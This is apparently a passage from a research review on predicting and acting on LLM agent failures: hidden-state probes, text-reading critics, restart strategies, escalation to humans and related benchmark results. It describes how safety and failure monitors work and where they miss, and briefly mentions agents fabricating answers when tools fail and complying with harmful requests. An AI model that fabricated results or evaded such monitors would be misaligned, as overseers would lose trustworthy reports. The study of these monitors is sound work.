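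In agents, too, the evidence grows as the run proceeds. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained predictors on visible features of the SWE-agent runs, such as message lengths, errors and repetition:

| Turns observed | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Short runs dropping out cannot explain all of this increase, because the within-task AUROC also rose among the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Training directly on same-task pairs helped only a little early on, with an AUROC of 0.547 after five turns. On SWE-rebench, by contrast, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 for the first twenty turns.

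The difference may be due to the agents. The SWE-agent runs came from Llama-3 models, and the SWE-rebench runs came from the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B. Within the SWE-agent collection, the AUROC after ten turns was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, stronger models also had less predictable failures (a rank correlation of −0.66), with an AUROC of 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The figures for single models are rough, since the collection has only 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 59 per model, but the trend suggests that failure monitors work less well on stronger agents. A weak agent may fail visibly, for example by repeating a command, whereas a strong agent's failed run can look much like a successful one.

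Some published results also exaggerate how early the evidence appears, because they measure progress as a fraction of the finished run. An operator can't tell when a run is 25% complete until it ends. In a reconstruction of *Automata*, a monitor that summarises the agent's actions, the AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% mark but 0.566 after a fixed number of turns at about the same point. The run's final length, which determines where the 25% mark falls, gave 0.614 by itself. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* and a paper by He and colleagues also take readings at fractions of the finished solution, although *Geometric Signatures* had similar results at a fixed 64 tokens.

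### Settled but wrong

An agent can also be predictable in ways unrelated to success. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) tested whether hidden states show that an agent has settled on a course of action. Llama-3.1-70B used search tools to answer 100 HotpotQA questions ten times each. For each question, they compared the hidden states of the ten runs after step 4 by cosine similarity. When the states were more alike, the runs later varied less in length (r = −0.35). The same relationship appeared in two other models and on a second set of questions.

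Similar hidden states did not mean correct answers. The average similarity was 0.903 for questions the agent usually got right and 0.932 for those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could be due to chance. Separate probes trained to predict whether a single run would be correct had AUROCs of 0.34 to 0.56. Mehta and Datta say this is because correctness depended mostly on the question: the agent got 64 questions right every time and 23 wrong every time. This explanation is incomplete, because a probe that recognised hard questions should then have done well. Perhaps 100 questions were too few for a probe to learn which ones are hard.

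Given three partial runs of a question, a monitor could predict whether the agent's behaviour would vary, with a mean AUROC of 0.81, but that figure appears to come from an easier test that compared only the most and least variable fifths of the questions. The monitor may not need hidden states, because the similarity of the documents that the runs had retrieved predicted variation better (r = −0.63). Once Mehta and Datta controlled for the full text of those documents, the hidden states added nothing detectable. An operator could use such a monitor to decide which questions to run more times, but stopping early because the runs agree would also leave confident mistakes uncorrected.

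*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) reports a similar problem with probes for unsafe behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, hidden states identified the subject area of the prompt almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). The best probe for what the model would do next had an AUROC of 0.801, but was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. A probe trained in one subject area and tested in another gave no benefit in five of six cases.

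In one study, a direction in the hidden states of a Qwen coding model perfectly separated a fine-tuned version from the original. When used as an alarm, however, it never passed its threshold in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe course of action. Unsafe actions are different from task failures, but a probe for task failure can also be excellent at recognising the situations in its training data and still provide little evidence about the model's next action.

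For single tool calls, a probe may be useful even if it only recognises situations in which the agent tends to fail. Ke and colleagues apply their probes at the end of the prompt, so the probes can't distinguish between two attempts at the same prompt. But if an agent nearly always makes the wrong call in a certain situation, an operator should check the call even without evidence about that particular attempt.

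### When is it worth stopping a run?

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how useful the two kinds of evidence are by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. At each step, a policy chose an unsolved task, drew one of its recorded runs at random and deducted that run's tokens from the budget. The aim was to solve as many different tasks as possible.

With 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 53.0 tasks on average when it took them in turn. It solved 166.6 when the policy ranked tasks by the other model's success rate divided by the average number of tokens per attempt, and 172.9 when the policy used Qwen's own true success rates.

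Stopping runs early did not increase the number of tasks solved. The researchers used *Automata* to stop Laguna's runs after five turns and tuned the threshold on separate tasks. Adding this to a policy that already chose tasks well reduced the number solved by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, though every confidence interval included zero. A policy that only stopped runs solved 17.2 to 49.0 fewer tasks than one that only chose tasks, and did no better than taking tasks in turn.

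They then simulated monitors with different within-task AUROCs. Stopping Laguna's runs after five turns began to help at an AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and at about 0.93 with 5 million. If the monitor made most of its errors on hard tasks, the required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor gave no benefit with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, though it did with 25 million. This is probably because a policy with a small budget uses it on easy tasks, where there are few failing runs to stop.

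The early monitors in the study had within-task AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55, far below 0.84, but 0.84 isn't a general pass mark. In the replay, a policy can score better by skipping hard tasks, which doesn't help a customer who needs one particular task done. The policy also has information that many operators lack: another model's results on the same tasks and the average cost of each task. When the researchers took the other model's results from a less similar setting, on SWE-rebench, the policy solved 46.1 tasks with 2 million tokens, compared with 52.5 when it started with no information. The replayed monitor read the agent's actions rather than its hidden states, and nobody has repeated the experiment with live agents.

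The replay doesn't contradict the token savings that Ruan and colleagues reported, because the two results measure different things. A monitor that only recognises hard tasks can save a lot of tokens and still let 90% of the successful runs finish, as in the Django example. The runs it wrongly stops will mostly be the rare successes on hard tasks.

### Give up, hand over or try again?

Evidence that a task is hard is enough for some decisions. An operator can send the task to a stronger model, pass it to a person or decline it without knowing whether the current attempt is worse than usual. Making such a decision before the run starts, using the task description or a probe on the prompt, takes less compute than waiting for an alarm in turn 3.

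A retry is different, because the new attempt faces the same task. Suppose a fresh attempt takes T turns and succeeds with probability p. An alarm comes after t turns, and the current run would still succeed with probability q. If attempts are independent and all take T turns, restarting gives a better chance of success per remaining turn only if

q < p × (T − t) / T.

If the alarm reflects only the difficulty of the task, q equals p and the condition is never met. The operator should then let the run finish or give up on the task, since a restart discards the turns already taken without improving the chance of success. With T = 10, t = 3 and p = 0.3, a restart is worthwhile only if the run's chance of success has dropped below 0.21 when the alarm sounds.

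Whether restarting helps depends on how well the monitor separates failed from successful runs of the same task. Suppose the scores of the two groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the threshold allows 10% false alarms. With a within-task AUROC of 0.55, 24% of the runs that trigger an alarm would succeed if left to continue, so restarting them would be a mistake. With an AUROC of 0.65, only 16% would succeed, and restarting would help. The required AUROC is much lower than 0.84 because here the operator wants this task solved and can't switch to an easier one, but the early probes on coding agents still don't reach it. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, which does restart runs, includes pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task in its training and raises no alarms in the first 20 steps.

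## When does retrying, warning the agent or asking a human improve the outcome?

Acting on an alarm raises an agent's success rate only if the response saves more runs than it ruins. A needless restart or warning can make a run fail that would have succeeded, so even a monitor that predicts failure well can lower the agent's success rate. Nearly all measurements of this effect come from monitors that read text, and the one trial in which a hidden-state probe triggered advice to the agent is very small.

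### Recovery and disruption

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, run an agent on the same N tasks twice, once alone and once with a monitor that can intervene. Suppose the agent alone fails F tasks and solves S. With the monitor, C of the F failures become successes (recoveries), and B of the S successes become failures (disruptions). The failure rate is p = F/N, the recovery rate is r = C/F and the disruption rate is d = B/S. The success rate therefore changes by

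(C − B)/N = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

This is positive only if

p > d / (r + d).

If an intervention saves 20% of failing runs and ruins 20% of successful ones, it helps only an agent that fails more than half the time.

In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, the simulated household, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time. The monitor's interventions had a recovery rate of about 12% and a disruption rate of about 56%, so the threshold was 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The failure rate was above it, and the formula gives a gain of

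0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045,

or 4.5 percentage points. The intervention ruined more than half of the successful runs and still helped, because there were so few of them.

### A critic that made agents worse

The monitor in these experiments is a "critic", a 0.6-billion-parameter language model that reads the text of the run, not the agent's hidden states, and estimates how likely the run is to fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on steps from held-out tasks. When its estimate passes 0.6, the system responds in one of two ways. Rollback undoes the agent's last action, restores the environment and lets the agent try again. The other response lets the action stand but appends a warning that the action may lead to failure and that the agent should reconsider. Each run allows up to three interventions.

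Vasudev and colleagues tested both responses with and without recalibrating the critic's scores, for a total of four settings. The benchmarks were HotpotQA, ALFWorld and GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require web searches and other tools. The table gives the success rates.

| Benchmark and agent | No critic | Best setting | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
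| HotpotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

Even in the best setting for each pairing, the change ranged from a loss of 30 points to a gain of 2.8. The large losses with MiniMax are beyond doubt. Many of the others could be chance, because GAIA had only 30 tasks, too few to reliably detect changes smaller than about 12 points. The gain of 2.8 points is also uncertain. Its one-sided p-value was 0.014, but it is the best of four settings, and multiplying by four to correct for that gives 0.056.

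In every HotpotQA run that the critic ruined, it had intervened in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have answered correctly straight away. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. Qwen had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, at once. The critic raised an alarm, so the agent started searching, the search triggered another alarm, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax, the share of HotpotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

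The critic was much less accurate in use than its AUROC of 0.94 suggests. In one set of 100 HotpotQA questions, Qwen alone solved 58, but the critic intervened at least three times on 78, including at least 36 of those Qwen could solve alone. Intervening equally often at random moments gave a success rate of 49%, compared with 51% for the critic. The AUROC pools steps from 21 test tasks, and long failing runs contribute far more steps than runs that end at once, so it is probably a poor measure of the critic's first judgement on an easy question. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that accurate prediction can fail to help than the paper's title implies.

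Simple changes to the critic didn't fix the problem. Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 on HotpotQA with Qwen, and even the best left the success rate 3 points below that of the agent alone. They also trained a 14-billion-parameter critic, but its AUROC was at most 0.927, slightly below the small critic's. They blame the limited variety of the training data, and they didn't test the larger critic's interventions. Allowing interventions only after step 5 reduced the harm on HotpotQA, where the success rate was 53%, but on ALFWorld it removed the gain, leaving Qwen at 4.3% with rollback and 5.8% with warnings.

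The effect of the warning's wording depended on the agent. Replacing the warning with one that the agent's own model wrote for the specific situation raised Qwen's success rate on HotpotQA from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached without warnings. The same change lowered MiniMax's rate from 36.7% to 24.7%.

### What would a perfect monitor achieve?

Vasudev and colleagues also calculated the gain on HotpotQA if rollback affected only the runs that fail without it. The disruption rate would then be zero and the gain would be p·r, which came to 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would gain 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points for the same models, but this requires a second complete run and perfect selection. On the eight HotpotQA tasks where two of Qwen's runs had different outcomes, the critic picked the successful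 run only twice.

This ceiling of 4 to 8 points is the result most relevant to hidden-state probes. It already assumes perfect prediction, so a probe that triggered the same rollbacks would face much the same limit, though the limit could differ somewhat if the probe's alarms came at different steps. The formula applies to any monitor, but the measured values of r and d don't carry over, since they depend on which runs trigger an alarm and when. A probe with few false alarms in the first two steps could avoid most of the damage seen on HotpotQA.

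The ceiling also belongs to these two simple responses. A response that gives the agent better information could have a much higher recovery rate.

### Can a small pilot predict the effect?

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the monitor before deploying it, estimating p, r and d, and switching the interventions on only if p is clearly above the threshold. A pilot of this size would reveal a loss as large as MiniMax's, but it would detect small gains much less reliably.

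The percentages from the ALFWorld pilot match three passes through the 50 tasks, or 150 runs, in which the interventions recovered 16 of 134 failures and disrupted 9 of 16 successes. If recoveries and disruptions were equally likely, a split at least this favourable would occur about 11% of the time. The condition p > d/(r + d) is equivalent to C > B, so the formula's gain of 4.5 points is the pilot's own result, which was 4.7 points before rounding, and doesn't count as a successful forecast.

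A real forecast would apply the pilot's rates to new data. On the full set of 202 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed 94.2% of the time without the critic. With r = 12% and d = 56%, the formula predicts a gain of about 8 points, but rollback gained only 1.1 or 2.1. Rates pooled over HotpotQA and GAIA predict even less accurately. For Qwen, they were r = 17% and d = 22%, so the critic should help when Qwen fails more than 56% of tasks. Qwen failed 81% of GAIA tasks, yet success fell in every setting. The pooled rates also predict the wrong direction of change for GLM on GAIA. An operator therefore has to run the pilot on the tasks the agent will face, and can then check directly whether success went up.

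Chance also inflates both rates. If an agent has a 10% chance of solving any task and runs twice with no monitor, the second run will, on average, solve 10% of the tasks the first run failed and fail 90% of the tasks it solved. These would count as a 10% recovery rate and a 90% disruption rate, although nothing intervened. The recovered and disrupted tasks cancel out in the overall change, so the success rates in the table are still a fair comparison. But part of the 56% disruption rate on ALFWorld may be ordinary variation between runs. To separate that variation from the effect of the intervention, a study needs a control group that gets a fresh attempt and no other help.

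### Restarting a coding agent with its old edits

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* includes such a control and found larger gains from a more helpful restart. Its monitor is also a 0.6-billion-parameter language model that reads text. Its input is the bug report, the agent's last eight steps of reasoning, actions and results, and the latest step that changed the code. Linear layers make the final prediction from the monitor's hidden states rather than the agent's, so the method also works with agents whose internals are closed.

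The monitor raises no alarms during the first 20 steps of a run, which can last up to 100 steps, because early scores were noisy. This is consistent with how little evidence there is about the whole run at that stage. The researchers found that this delay gave the best balance, and it also avoids the computation of running the monitor on those steps. After that, the monitor stops a run only when several steps have scored as likely failures.

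After an alarm, the same model starts the task again with a fresh budget. A "cold" restart gives it nothing from the old run. An informed restart gives it the old code edits as a patch that it can inspect, apply or remove. The patch starts switched off, and the prompt describes it as an unverified lead from a stopped attempt. The new run doesn't include the old conversation, because the researchers found that written summaries drew the agent back into the same faulty reasoning.

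The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, averaged over five runs of 100 test tasks. The percentages in the column headings are the target false-alarm rates.

| Agent's model | No monitor | Informed, 10% | Cold, 10% | Informed, 25% | Cold, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 52.2% | 50.8% | 52.0% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 69.8% | 67.2% | 71.8% | 66.8% |
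| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | 65.2% | 64.0% | 65.2% | 63.6% |

For Qwen3.6-27B at the 25% target, the monitor stopped 38.8 of every 100 runs, of which about 22.8 would have failed and 16.0 would have succeeded. The cold restart recovered 20.2% of these failures (4.6 runs) and lost 27.5% of these successes (4.4 runs). The informed restart recovered 28.9% of the failures (6.6 runs) and lost 8.8% of the successes (1.4 runs). The same alarms therefore produced a net improvement of 0.2 points with the cold restart and 5.2 points with the informed restart.

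The accuracy a monitor needs depends on the response to its alarms. Let r′ be the share of correctly stopped runs that the restart recovers and d′ the share of wrongly stopped runs that it loses. Restarting helps if the share of alarms that are right exceeds d′ / (r′ + d′). For the cold restart, the threshold is 58%, and 59% of the monitor's alarms were right, so restarting barely broke even. For the informed restart, 23% would have been enough. A hidden-state monitor with mediocre precision could be useful if the operator had a good way to restart the agent.

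Most of the benefit came from preserving good work. After an alarm, the system lets the agent finish its next group of edits in the old run, then stops that run after five steps without a further edit. Of the runs that were stopped but would have succeeded, 8.8% were lost this way, compared with 18.8% when runs were stopped immediately at the alarm.

The informed restart used 43.8% more tokens than running each task once without a monitor, while the cold restart used 18.2% more. Tokens per solved task rose by about a third. The comparison between the two restarts therefore doesn't control for token use, and the paper doesn't test whether using the same number of tokens for extra attempts at some tasks would do as well. The 5.2-point gain is 26 of 500 test runs on a single benchmark.

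In one system tested in the same experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 sent the agent written corrections during the run. The corrections raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate by 4.2 points but lowered the stronger Qwen3.6-27B's by 3.2 points. Like the MiniMax results, this suggests that advice can do the most harm to agents that were doing well without it.

### Telling the agent which check failed

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports the largest improvement, a rise in task success from 52% to 73%. Its system doesn't use hidden states either. A statistical monitor learns the pattern of healthy runs from each step's text, token probabilities, tool calls and timing, and raises an alarm when a run departs from it. Fixed checks also recompute the total in the agent's answer from its tool results and confirm that the agent made every call the task requires.

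In the repair experiment, after a check failed, the system returned the agent to the last step at which it had gathered facts, gave it one of several hints and let it continue. Dubey tried each hint three times on 55 runs that had gone wrong.

| What the agent received after the rollback | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only a fresh attempt | 16% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
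| An instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The details of the error, with values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Fresh attempts recovered 16% of cases by luck, so the hint that named the failed check accounts for the other 29 points. It was the only hint whose advantage over a fresh attempt remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The more detailed hint didn't increase recovery further, even though it contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases.

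The disruption rate was zero because the checks flagged none of the 64 correct runs among the 120 tested. Dubey had written the checks after inspecting failures in an earlier set of runs, and tested them unchanged on these new ones. With only 64 correct runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.6%. The tasks also suit this approach unusually well, because a short program can verify a total. Few programs could check whether a bug report has the right fix or a customer got good advice.

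A probe's alarm gives the agent only a score, so an operator would have to find out separately what had gone wrong. Probes for particular errors, such as a missed tool call, could supply a label, but no experiment has compared a probe's label with Dubey's named checks. *Sentry* (2026) uses text to make a similar distinction between errors. If an action has an invalid format, the agent gets the required format and must output a corrected action. If the agent seems stuck or its reasoning doesn't match the evidence, it gets advice from a stored collection of past repairs, and the system checks a few steps later whether it recovered.

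Retrying doesn't help with some failures. In 25 live runs with deliberately introduced faults, it reliably fixed only those where the agent had drifted from its goal, succeeding in four out of five. When a tool was broken, the agent fetched the same broken result again, so the best response was to stop early. In one kind of loop, stopping early ended the runs after 10 steps instead of 30.

Retries can also be dangerous outside a benchmark, because some real actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, whereas ALFWorld can restore an earlier state exactly. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests tools that may complete an action and still report an error. Agents that simply retried often repeated actions that had already succeeded, such as sending a customer the same message twice. The paper found that checking the state of the outside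 system before each retry prevented many of these duplicates, so a failure monitor that retries tool calls needs the same check.

### Warnings based on hidden states

Khan and Khan (2026), in *The cognitive companion*, tested whether acting on a probe's predictions changes a model's behaviour. They used a logistic probe on layer 28 of Gemma 4 E4B to predict whether the model was repeating itself, drifting off topic or stuck. When the probe predicted one of these problems, the system added guidance to the prompt for the next step. The mean effect on their quality measure was +0.471 standardised units. The guidance helped most on open-ended tasks that tend to produce loops, but made no difference or lowered quality on more structured tasks such as algorithms.

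The study justifies little more than a larger trial. The probe had 35 training examples with approximate labels, each condition had three runs of six steps, and the evaluation partly relied on the model judging its own work. The tasks were reasoning exercises, including the liar paradox, so the results may not apply to agents that use tools.

The probe in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* predicted whether a tool was needed with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. Acting on its predictions cut tool calls by 48%, with a 1.7% loss of accuracy. The reduction in calls is useful, but the agent didn't solve more tasks.

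*PaaT* ("Probe as a Tool") lets the agent choose when to call a function during a run that returns probe-based estimates of its confidence and of how likely it is to refuse a request. The agent can then change its plan without any change to the model's weights. Alternatively, the surrounding system can insert these estimates into the agent's context automatically or act on them itself.

On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, letting agents request the signal through a function call reduced how often they complied, while inserting it automatically sometimes increased compliance. On small models, enforcement by the surrounding system more than halved compliance. These results measure harmful compliance, so they don't show that an agent would use a failure score well, and an agent that is confidently wrong may never request one. Still, the results match the mixed effects of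 warnings in the text-based studies, in that the same signal can help or harm depending on how it reaches the agent.

An operator also needs records to learn that an intervention was a mistake. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) describes a deployed system with rules that warn the agent, for example, after 14 exploratory actions in a row without progress. The designers had also included a rule to end long runs, but switched it off after finding that tasks lasting more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time.

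### When is it worth asking a person?

If a reviewer always fixes a failing run, an operator should escalate when

p × L > c,

where p is the probability that this run will fail, L is the cost of a failure and c is the cost of a review. Suppose a failed run costs $50 and a review costs $5. The operator should then escalate any run with more than a 10% chance of failing.

In the earlier example of an agent that fails 10% of the time, 61% of the monitor's alarms were right. A run with an alarm therefore has an expected loss of about $30, well above the $5 price of a review. A run without an alarm has a 3.4% chance of failing and an expected loss of $1.70, so reviewing it would cost more than it saves. Over 1,000 runs, reviewing the 115 alarms costs $575 and prevents 70 failures, or $3,500 of losses. Reviewing all 1,000 runs would cost $5,000 and prevent $5,000 of losses.

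Real reviewers miss problems and sometimes spoil good work. If the reviewer fixes a share f of failing runs and ruins a share b of sound ones, the rule becomes

p·f·L − (1 − p)·b·L > c,

which is the recovery and disruption formula in money. Dubey measured a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge of agent runs. It detected 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of sound runs. A reviewer that fixed every failure it detected and ruined every run it wrongly flagged would raise the break-even point in this example from 10% to about 25%.

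Both versions of the rule assume that all failing runs are equally fixable. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, show that this can be badly wrong. They replayed ALFWorld runs up to a chosen point and then tried three continuations: letting the agent carry on, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. Where the predicted failure probability was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. When quitting was best, a handover usually wouldn't have improved the outcome enough to justify the expert's time. Better calibration doesn't help, because two runs with the same true chance of failing can differ in whether anyone can save them.

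Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the same inputs and type of predictor but trained the monitor to predict the value of handing over at that point, instead of whether the agent would fail. The average loss compared with the best available choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09 on their utility scale, which subtracts penalties for steps and interventions from the value of the outcome. That test assumed an ideal expert would take over. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over, the new controller handed over 35% of runs and 45% succeeded, compared with 48% handed over and 37% succeeding for a controller based on failure probability.

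The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention was only to have the same model check its answer. The method also needs an environment that researchers can replay to try the different continuations. Where that is possible, an operator could train a hidden-state probe on the same kind of label.

No one seems to have published measurements of how much work hidden-state failure monitors create for human reviewers. The closest figures are the handover rates of 35% and 48%, but a stronger model, not a person, took over those runs. Khan and Khan describe a mode that alerts a human operator, but all their experiments sent guidance straight to the agent. An operator who wants to use the escalation rule would have to measure how long a review takes and how often the reviewer fixes the run.

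## How do probes compare with monitors that read text and with process reward models?

A language model computes its hidden states from the text it has processed, so a perfect reader of the same text could predict a failure at least as well as any probe. Gao states this as a formal proposition. Let O be everything the model has processed up to the moment of the prediction, A the hidden state and Y the outcome. Because A is a fixed function of O, written A = f(O), any alarm rule g that uses the hidden state is also a rule that uses the text:

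g(A) = g(f(O)).

In information theory notation, I(Y; A | O) = 0, which means that A adds no information about Y once O is known.

A perfect text monitor with unlimited computing power could run a copy of the agent's model on the text and apply the probe to the copy, so a probe can outperform real text monitors only for practical reasons. It may need fewer labelled runs, because the agent's model has already learned, for example, to relate a price on a page to a limit in the instruction, while a classifier that starts from word counts has to learn this from the runs. It may need less computation, because the agent's model produces the hidden states anyway. It may also give its score sooner, because a second language model used as a monitor has to process the transcript before it can raise an alarm.

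Gao points out that these advantages need their own evidence. Researchers would have to train both monitors on increasing numbers of examples to show that a probe needs less data, and give both the same resources to show that it needs less computation, but Gao's comparisons do neither.

The argument also assumes that the observer can read all the text in the model's context. A customer using a closed model may not see its reasoning, and a log may omit the system prompt or truncate long tool results. A probe can then use information that the observer lacks, although showing the observer the missing text might work just as well.

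A monitor that reads text can miss many errors if it doesn't see the relevant text. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changed one argument in an agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, according to a program that compared the runs with the correct tool results. Three language models judged the same answers against a short description of the task, and their majority verdict showed a rise of only 2.5 points, which could be chance. A judge that sees only the task description and the answer can't tell that a plausible temperature belongs to the wrong city.

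Gao's text monitors were fairly strong. For refusals and AgentDojo, they included predictions by Qwen-14B, a larger model than the ones being monitored. Adding hidden states still raised detection of refusals on requests absent from training, by 8.3 percentage points at the 5% false-alarm budget and 3.4 points at the 10% budget. On AgentDojo, the text monitor had an AUROC of 0.902 and the probe 0.892 in cross-validation before the test, and combining them didn't help. So whether hidden states add anything depends on the event being detected as well as on how good the text monitor is.

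### Fixed rules

The text monitors that need the least compute are short programs. Gurram tested one that stops an agent at its second tool error, or when its answer contains a number that appears in no tool result. It takes about 7 microseconds per run and needs no training.

With an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, the monitor stopped 33.5% of 600 tasks, which lowered the share of all tasks that ended in a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%. Stopping the same number of tasks at random would have lowered it to 37.1%, so the monitor's choice of which tasks to stop accounts for only about 4 points of the 23-point drop.

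The error-counting rule stopped 139 tasks, and the agent without a monitor got 85% of these wrong, compared with 56% of all tasks. The number rule did much worse, partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported numbers. It stopped 62 tasks, of which the unmonitored agent got only 24% wrong.

Those results relied on crude labels made by matching words in the answer. Gurram also used the stricter checking program on the 475 tasks where it applied. The monitor had stopped 186 of these tasks, and the unmonitored agent had failed 100 of those 186. Stopping 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 failures. Some of this gap is ordinary variation between runs, but there is no sign that the monitor picked out failures.

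Rules written for a particular task can work better, as Dubey's checks of totals showed, but they can't detect errors that their authors didn't anticipate.

### Models trained on recorded runs

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reduces each step of a run to a label, such as "search" or "edit", and counts which labels follow which. The result is a finite-state machine with one state for each label plus a starting state. Across twelve collections of agent runs, the machines had 7 to 43 states.

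The map gives a probability for each next action. If C(q, a) is the number of times action a followed state q in the recorded runs, C(q) is the total number of actions recorded after q, and there are k possible actions, then

P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + 1) / (C(q) + k), and surprise = −log₂ P(a | q).

Suppose an agent has ten possible actions, and the recordings contain 90 actions that came right after an edit. The agent ran the tests in 59 of these cases and never searched the web. After adding one to each action's count, the probability of running the tests is 60/100, a surprise of 0.7 bits, and the probability of a web search is 1/100, a surprise of 6.6 bits. A set of decision trees predicts failure from such surprises, how often the run visits each state, the message lengths and the number of errors.

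On finished runs, the AUROC reached 0.941 for customer-service tasks about phone accounts and 0.799 for coding tasks. But a monitor has to work on unfinished runs, and a quarter of the way through the coding runs, the AUROC was 0.66. The reconstruction by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues showed that even an AUROC measured partway through a run, like this one, partly depends on the length of the finished run.

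Cho and colleagues also tested a simpler live monitor that raises an alarm when the agent keeps cycling through a few states. On the coding runs, 84.3% of which failed, the monitor caught 95.5% of failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. Out of 1,000 runs, these rates imply about 805 correct alarms and 132 false ones. Only 157 of those runs would succeed, so the monitor would flag about 84% of the successful runs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.904. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914.

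One clear advantage of the approach over a probe is that it doesn't depend on one model's internals. On customer-service tasks, Cho and colleagues trained failure predictors on one model's runs and tested them on another's. The mean AUROC was 0.786, compared with 0.877 when both sets of runs came from the same model.

PrefixGuard, the monitor by Huang and colleagues, also uses the wording of each step. A program splits the step into fields such as the action, the tool's arguments and the result, and turns them into word counts weighted by rarity. A small network then gives the step a weight for each of 16 or 32 learned event types. A recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the steps so far, estimates how likely the run is to fail within a chosen number of steps. The only label needed for training is the final outcome of each run.

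PrefixGuard detected 56% to 93% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark, at a threshold meant for 10% false alarms. It ranked failures better than four older event-log monitors in all 24 combinations of benchmark and warning period, and its alarms came earlier.

Most of that advantage seems to come from using the full text of each step. Removing the event types from the full system slightly improved results on all four benchmarks, and removing the running summary improved them on two.

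Huang and colleagues haven't measured how PrefixGuard performs on tasks or agents that were absent from its training data. It may therefore detect some failures by recognising tasks that usually fail, and its detection rates could be lower on new tasks. However, PrefixGuard was trained on runs from 39 models. A probe can't pool data across models, since each model has its own hidden states, so an operator with many recorded runs from several models may have more usable data for a text monitor than for a probe.

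A text monitor can also make its alarms easier to understand than a single probe score, which doesn't point to any particular action. Huang and colleagues convert PrefixGuard's events into a small state machine that shows where runs diverge. In one customer-service run, the agent had to restore multimedia messaging on a customer's phone. The first alarm came at step 13, and the run ended in failure at step 20. A successful run of the same task began the same way, but its agent switched the phone from 2G to a faster network, while the failing agent kept repeating other repairs.

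### A second language model as supervisor

A language model can supervise an agent by reading its transcript and objecting when something looks wrong, without training on recorded runs. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested this in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and made the tools return errors, deny access or return only part of the data. The supervisor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents.

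In an early version, the supervisor decided whether each final answer was made up. Of its 118 vetoes, 39 rejected correct answers and 46 rejected wrong ones. Kaynar and colleagues explain that the supervisor was judging correctness without a way to verify it.

They therefore moved most of the checking into ordinary code. One check recomputes sums and averages from the rows the agent retrieved. Another looks for the answer's main values in the tool results, and if the answer has no checkable value, the system asks the agent to restate it. The language model checks only whether the agent answered the question it was asked, though it can also send the agent advice during the run after an error. A veto returns the answer to the agent for one revision, so a mistaken veto needn't ruin the run.

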